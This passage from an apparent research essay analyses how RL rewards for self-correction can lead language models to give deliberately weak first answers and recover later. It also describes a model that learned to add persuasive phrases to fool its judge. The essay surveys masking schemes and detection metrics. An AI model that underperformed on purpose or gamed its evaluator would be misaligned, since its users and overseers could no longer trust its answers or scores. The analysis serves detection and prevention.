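This rule seems to leave a small gap. Suppose all 16 final answers to an easy question are right, 12 after a right first answer and 4 after a wrong one. If this stage keeps the same reward, as the description implies, the average reward is 0.81. The 12 fully correct outputs get only 0.75, so their advantage is −0.58 and the update makes their right first answers less likely. The group has no wrong final answers that could be used to balance it, which would fix this. Scoring each first answer on r1 alone, relative to the other first answers, would close the gap.

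A run that skipped the opening stage averaged 69.8. Ding and colleagues do not report that it had the instability they saw when training every token, which suggests that the selective rule provides much of the protection. However, the run also used the recombined pairs, and the paper gives no separate first-answer accuracy for it.

Other systems restrict credit in related ways. *ScRPO* (2025) puts a model's wrong solutions into new prompts that ask for an analysis and a corrected solution. The reward depends on whether the corrected solution is right, but the update trains only the analysis tokens. *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) has one model act, reflect on what it did, and edit a set of notes for later attempts. As with a shared first turn, it compares each reflection only with other reflections on the same attempt, so that a reflection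 doesn't get credit for the quality of the attempt itself.

Partly separating the rewards for each turn only partly protects against a deliberately weak first step. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes MT-GRPO, which credits early turns with their own reward plus a portion of the final outcome. If that outcome contained a bonus of c·(r2 − r1) and the first turn received a share λ of it, the net weight on r1 would be 1 − λ·c. With SCoRe's multiplier of 10, any share above a tenth would make the weight negative.

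The same approach can protect a step in the middle of an episode. In Abbasloo and Cheng's method, Self-Disagreement, the model answers a question, argues against its answer, then judges that argument and answers again. A weak argument would make the last step easier, so they exclude the argument's tokens from training. This removes any direct reward for weakening the argument.

### How the first answer changes anyway

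Leaving the first answer's tokens out of the update does not freeze the first answer, because the same parameters produce both answers. A small update that reinforces a revision changes the log-probability of a first answer by roughly

step size × advantage × (∇ log π(first answer) · ∇ log π(revision))

The product in brackets is large and positive when the parameter changes that make the revision more likely also make the first answer more likely. This is often true of two answers to the same question in the same style. In that case, learning to write 102 on the second attempt at 17 × 6 also makes 102 more likely on the first.

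When Kumar and colleagues applied reinforcement learning only to second attempts, accuracy rose on both first and second attempts. In MM-ReCoder, the average score of the first chart rose from 75.2 before reinforcement learning to 79.8 after the stage that trained only revisions.

The side effect can also make first answers worse on problems outside the training benchmark. Cho and colleagues' baseline with first programs sampled in advance raised all three models' first-answer accuracy on the training benchmark. But on ODEX, a set of 439 programming problems, the Qwen model's first-answer accuracy fell from 21.2% to 10.9%, while its final-answer accuracy rose to 24.6%. The Llama model's first-answer accuracy on HumanEval fell from 15.2% to 8.5%.

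The reward could not have encouraged the Qwen model's poor start, even though the poor start and large recovery resemble the exploit. The first programs were fixed before training, so the policy could not lower r1. The model more likely adapted to the revision prompt and became worse at the original one. A KL penalty on the first answer limits this drift, which is a good reason to combine it with masking, as Ding and colleagues do.

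### The cost, and the return to joint training

The first answer improves slowly when its improvement is only a side effect of training later answers. When Tang and colleagues trained their model on single attempts, using the same format and rule-based rewards, its charts scored 84.8. When they trained it on revisions of a shared first turn, its first charts scored 79.8, rising to 82.3 after training for twice as long. Training on single attempts would be better for users who see only the first answer.

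Most designers therefore train both steps eventually. Once they do, the model can learn to make the first step deliberately weak unless something else prevents it. SCoRe's second stage credits the improvement bonus only to the second attempt. MM-ReCoder's second stage rewards only the final chart, so it has no improvement term to exploit.

In other runs, Tang and colleagues trained both turns from the start, with a bonus for improvement and no direct reward for the first chart. The first charts got worse at every bonus size they tried.

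| Bonus for improvement | First chart | Final chart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.8 | 83.9 |
| 0.1 | 66.7 | 84.3 |
| 0.3 | 73.7 | 83.2 |
| 0.5 | 72.5 | 77.7 |

They did not test the bonus alone after the shared-first-turn stage. The break-even condition suggests that the exploit would be at least as attractive then, because a model that has learned to repair its charts loses less by starting with a bad one.

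Self-Disagreement trains both answers together from the start and relies on rewarding each one directly. A right first answer earns 1. A right final answer also earns 1, or 2 if the first answer and the argument against it were both wrong. A correct ruling adds 0.4, so an episode that is right throughout earns 2.4. A wrong first answer followed by a right final one earns 2.4 if the argument was also wrong and 1.4 if it was right, so starting with a mistake can at best match the reward for being right throughout.

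Supervised training before the reinforcement learning can also weaken first answers. Tang and colleagues taught MM-ReCoder the two-turn format by fine-tuning it on about 7,000 conversations written by a larger model, keeping only those in which the second chart scored at least 0.02 higher than the first. The average score of the model's first chart fell from 79.1 to 75.2. They attribute the drop to learning from another model's code instead of the true code for each chart. The filter may also have contributed, because it favored conversations whose first charts had room for improvement.

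## Detecting a deliberately weak first step

Reward hacking usually shows up as a training reward that rises while accuracy on held-out questions falls. This happened with Verma's search model and with the model in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), which was rewarded for solutions that a second model judged correct. That model learned to add phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer" to wrong solutions. Giving the second model the true answer on 1% of prompts prevented the drop in accuracy. Stopping training when held-out accuracy peaks can also avoid it.

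Neither remedy would detect a deliberately weak first step. Final answers can stay as accurate as before, so held-out accuracy gives no reason to stop. Better scoring doesn't help because the scores are already correct, since the second answer really is better than a bad first one. When Tang and colleagues gave their chart-drawing model a small bonus for improvement, the final charts and the rate of successful revision both looked better than without it, and the problem was visible only in the first charts.

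### What to record

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and then revises its answers. It later learns to withhold half of the correct answers it used to give on the first attempt, and to restore them all in the revision.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 60 | 30 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 6 | 36 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Final answer right | 66 | 66 |
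| Share of wrong first answers corrected | 15% | 51% |

Final accuracy is the same, and both measures of correction look much better. A designer therefore needs to plot the first-step score over training and compare it with the score from a run that has no improvement term. Comparing it only with the starting model's score is too lenient, because training usually raises first-answer accuracy, so a policy that withholds some answers can still score higher than it did at the start.

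The rates of change between answers help to explain a flat final score. Abbasloo and Cheng use a standard decomposition from population statistics that splits a change in final accuracy into two parts. Let p be first-answer accuracy, k the share of right first answers that the model keeps, and f the share of wrong ones that it fixes. For two attempts, the split is

change in final accuracy = Δp·(k − f) + [p′·Δk + (1 − p′)·Δf]

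where k and f are the old rates and p′ is the new first-answer accuracy. The first term is the effect of starting from better or worse answers, and the bracket is the effect of handling them differently. In the example, the first term is −25.5 points and the bracket is +25.5. A large negative first term offset by a large positive bracket is what the exploit would produce. The bracket alone would look like a new skill at correction.

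These rates need a baseline, because answers also change by chance. *Phantom Gains* (2026) counts the questions a model starts and stops answering correctly during self-training, and compares both counts with those of a frozen model. In one run, average accuracy rose only from 55.0% to 60.6%, but the model started answering 149 questions correctly and stopped answering 106 correctly. Normal rates also depend on the task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), models changed at most 2.1% of answers from right to wrong on SAT questions, but up to 13.25% on two other benchmarks.

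Comparing percentages can mislead when the groups differ in size. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote research reports and revised them after feedback. On presentation, one agent met 34% of the criteria it had previously failed and lost 16% of those it had previously met. Because it had previously met more criteria than it had failed, it gained 23 criteria but lost 33, a net loss of ten.

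Counting format failures separates outputs that no program can read from outputs that are readable but wrong. In Tang and colleagues' run with the bonus, 64.5% of the first programs ran, compared with 96.0% of the second. When both programs ran, the chart's score improved by an average of 10.1 points, compared with 0.2 in the run without the bonus. These figures imply that at least 11 of the 17.6 points gained between attempts came from repairing programs that had crashed, and about 6 came from improving poor charts whose programs had run. The model had therefore learned more than one way to start badly, and a designer who counted only crashes would have missed the poor charts.

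Testing a model with a prompt that asks for a single answer can show whether it has lost an ability or is withholding it. If the model does well on that prompt but gives a poor first answer when it can revise, it still has the ability. Mehrab and colleagues' successful model scored almost the same with one answer as with two. The same test on the version whose first box collapsed would show whether it could still draw a good box when asked for only one.

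The single-answer test works only if the model can tell from the prompt whether it will get a second attempt. In Kumar and colleagues' task, the opening prompt doesn't mention a second attempt, so a model that learned to give weak first answers would also give them when it has only one attempt. Its score would fall on every ordinary benchmark. That would make the decline easier to notice, but the test could no longer show whether the model had lost the ability to answer well. The correction rate is more useful here, because a model that suddenly fixes half of its mistakes without new information probably hasn't lost that ability.

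The advantages computed by the training algorithm also provide a more direct measure. When a group of samples contains both right and wrong first answers to the same question, a designer can compare the average advantage assigned to the tokens of the right first answers with the average for the wrong ones. If the wrong ones have the higher average, the update favours weak first answers, and this may show up before the first-step score falls. Comparing answers to the same question also removes differences in difficulty.

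### The Self-Disagreement study

Abbasloo and Cheng's method, Self-Disagreement, has a model argue against its own answer. They list deliberately weak first steps among the failures the method has to avoid. The model writes the argument in a separate context, without access to the reference answer, and has to object even when its first answer looks correct. Before answering again, it judges whether the answer given in the argument is correct.

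They trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B with GRPO, using eight samples per question. To leave room for correction, they kept only the questions that the starting model got right more than 5% and at most 60% of the time, which left 476 of 2,629. The reward adds points for correct answers and correct rulings, and subtracts 0.5 if the model gives up a correct answer or rejects a valid correction. If the first answer or the ruling is unreadable, the total reward is −0.75.

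A right first answer earns 1 point, but the reward for a right final answer doubles from 1 to 2 when the first answer and the argument were both wrong, which gives the model some incentive to start with a wrong answer. During training, the argument reached the right answer after 38% of wrong first answers. At that rate, a model that always ended on the right answer would average 1.62 points after a wrong first answer and 2 after a right one, excluding the reward for the ruling. The published reward therefore favours a right first answer even for a model that always recovers from a wrong one.

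Abbasloo and Cheng don't say which reward or model produced the exploit they saw in their codebase or how far first-answer accuracy fell, and they give no example. One reward variant they tested could have encouraged it, because it gives only 0.5 for a right first answer, keeps the doubling, and adds 0.3 when the model corrects itself. By the same calculation, a model that always recovered would average about 1.81 after a wrong start and 1.5 after a right one. Yet after 150 training steps, the model trained with this variant got 70.6% of first answers right, compared with 71.0% under the standard reward, a difference of one question in 327. The likely reason is that such recoveries were rare. When both the first answer and the challenger's answer were wrong, the untrained Qwen model reached the right answer only 3.5% of the time.

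Self-Disagreement's main check compares first-answer accuracy at matched training steps, and accuracy did not fall. The paper calls this a control rather than a result, because accuracy rose in every version trained. Self-Disagreement also passes a stricter comparison with training for accuracy alone. Averaged over nine benchmarks, its first answers were right 55.6% of the time on Qwen, against 54.1% for accuracy-only training. On Gemma, the figures were 36.9% and 37.0%.

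The decomposition also shows no sign of the exploit. Abbasloo and Cheng applied it to 327 questions, each challenged by 17 different models, and sorted the results by whether the first answer and the challenger's answer were right. Final accuracy on Qwen rose by 12.3 points, of which 1.3 came from a better mix of these starting situations and 11.1 from better handling of them. On Gemma, the mix contributed 0.5 points and the handling 14.8. Weaker first answers would have tended to make the mix's contribution negative.

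Another check is how often the final answer copied the challenger's. The rate was 0.693 in a version that rewarded only the first answer, between 0.393 and 0.419 in the versions that rewarded a correct ruling, and 0.705 in the version without a ruling. The models that defended their answers best copied least, so their gains didn't come from adopting whatever the challenger proposed. This is weaker evidence about the first step, because a model that withheld an answer could restore it without copying.

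Format failures stayed below 2% for both answers in every version except the SCoRe baseline on Gemma, where 4.8–5.4% of first answers were unreadable. That baseline's first answers also scored 4.1 points lower than those of accuracy-only training. If failures were equally common on the benchmarks, and the unreadable answers would otherwise have been right at the usual rate of about 37%, format failures would account for roughly 2 of the 4.1 points.

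The rest of the gap was uneven. On SAT mathematics, SCoRe's first answers scored 66.7%, with a standard deviation of 10.8 points across three seeds, against 85.2% for accuracy-only training. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, they scored higher, at 17.1% against 15.6%. This looks more like unstable training than a general habit of starting badly. But Abbasloo and Cheng measured SCoRe's later answers after a challenge, not after its own second attempt, so their results can't show whether weak first answers were followed by large recoveries.

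They also warn that their checks are one-sided, since a model that refuses good corrections would pass all of them. Their trained model moved in that direction. On Qwen, it kept a right answer against a wrong challenge 88.9% of the time, up from 53.3%, but it accepted a right correction only 53.3% of the time, down from 84.1%. When the penalty for refusing a right correction was quadrupled, the model accepted right corrections 6.5 percentage points more often and kept its right answers 5.3 points less often.

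### Other causes of the same pattern

A low first score followed by a large improvement may mean only that the first step earned no reward of its own and drifted, not that the reward favoured a weak start. Tang and colleagues' experiments include a control for this. In the run without a bonus, the first chart also had no reward of its own, yet its score rose during training. The bonus therefore explains the poor first charts much better than the missing reward does, although each setting had only one run. Drift can still be harmful, and a missing reward can also leave other incentives unopposed. The arbitrary first answers in PAG appeared after Jiang, Xiong and colleagues had removed the first answer's own reward.

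Weak formatting can produce a similar pattern in models not trained to revise. Tang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B, an off-the-shelf model, two attempts at each chart. On the second attempt, its average score rose by 1.5 points and the share of programs that ran rose by 10.7 points. The whole improvement came from repairing crashes, since the score fell by 1.0 on charts whose programs ran both times.

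Regrading answers with a checker that tolerates formatting errors can show whether a correction is real. *A-RSI* (2026), a study of models that train on tasks they generate themselves, gives examples in which both answers finish normally and the change from wrong to right remains after such regrading. If most apparent corrections disappear, the first answers had a formatting problem. The reward may still have caused that problem, because a policy can learn to start badly by breaking the format.

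A low start also leaves more room to improve. Sabharwal and colleagues found this in agents that received no training. They scored reports on 50 tasks against detailed criteria, and each agent rewrote its report twice after feedback. The second report's score correlated with the change in the third at −0.50 for GPT-4.1 and −0.34 for GPT-4.1-mini. For GPT-4.1, the reports that improved had averaged 44.7 before the last rewrite, compared with 66.2 for those that got worse. A weak report has more criteria left to meet, and an agent that rewrites a strong report from scratch can lose criteria it had already met.

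Part of this correlation is arithmetic. The earlier score is subtracted when calculating the change, so a report that scores low by bad luck will tend to show a large gain next time. If two sets of scores have the same spread and a correlation of ρ with each other, the correlation between the earlier score and the change is

−√((1 − ρ)/2)

The correlation between r1 and r2 − r1 is −0.50 when ρ is 0.5 and −0.34 when ρ is 0.77, even if the revisions do nothing on average. A negative correlation is therefore expected when first answers are honest, and is not evidence of the exploit. A drop in the first-step score during training is much harder to explain this way if it is measured on the same questions and a comparison run shows no drop.

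### What "deliberate" can mean

In its weaker sense, "deliberate" means that the reward selected the behaviour, which controlled runs can establish without access to the model's reasoning. Tang and colleagues, for example, call their model's poor first charts intentional, but they infer this from the scores.

In the stronger sense of "deliberately", the model plans to answer badly so that it can improve later. Evidence for that would be reasoning, written before the first answer, in which the model mentions the coming revision and chooses a wrong answer because of it. Ding and colleagues describe a model that worked out the right option and then submitted another. Their example comes close because it rules out an ordinary failure to solve the problem. But the model states no motive in the reasoning they describe, and training could have reinforced the mismatch without the model representing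 the reward.

A designer can count how often the last result in a model's reasoning differs from the first answer it submits. A rising count would indicate withheld answers rather than honest errors, at least in models that write out their work. The count would miss a model that reasons its way to a wrong first answer or skips the calculation until the second attempt.

Another test is to tell the model that it has only one attempt. If its first answers improve, the weakness depends on the prompt offering a revision. This doesn't show that the weakness is planned, because a habit tied to the wording of the two-attempt prompt would disappear in the same way.
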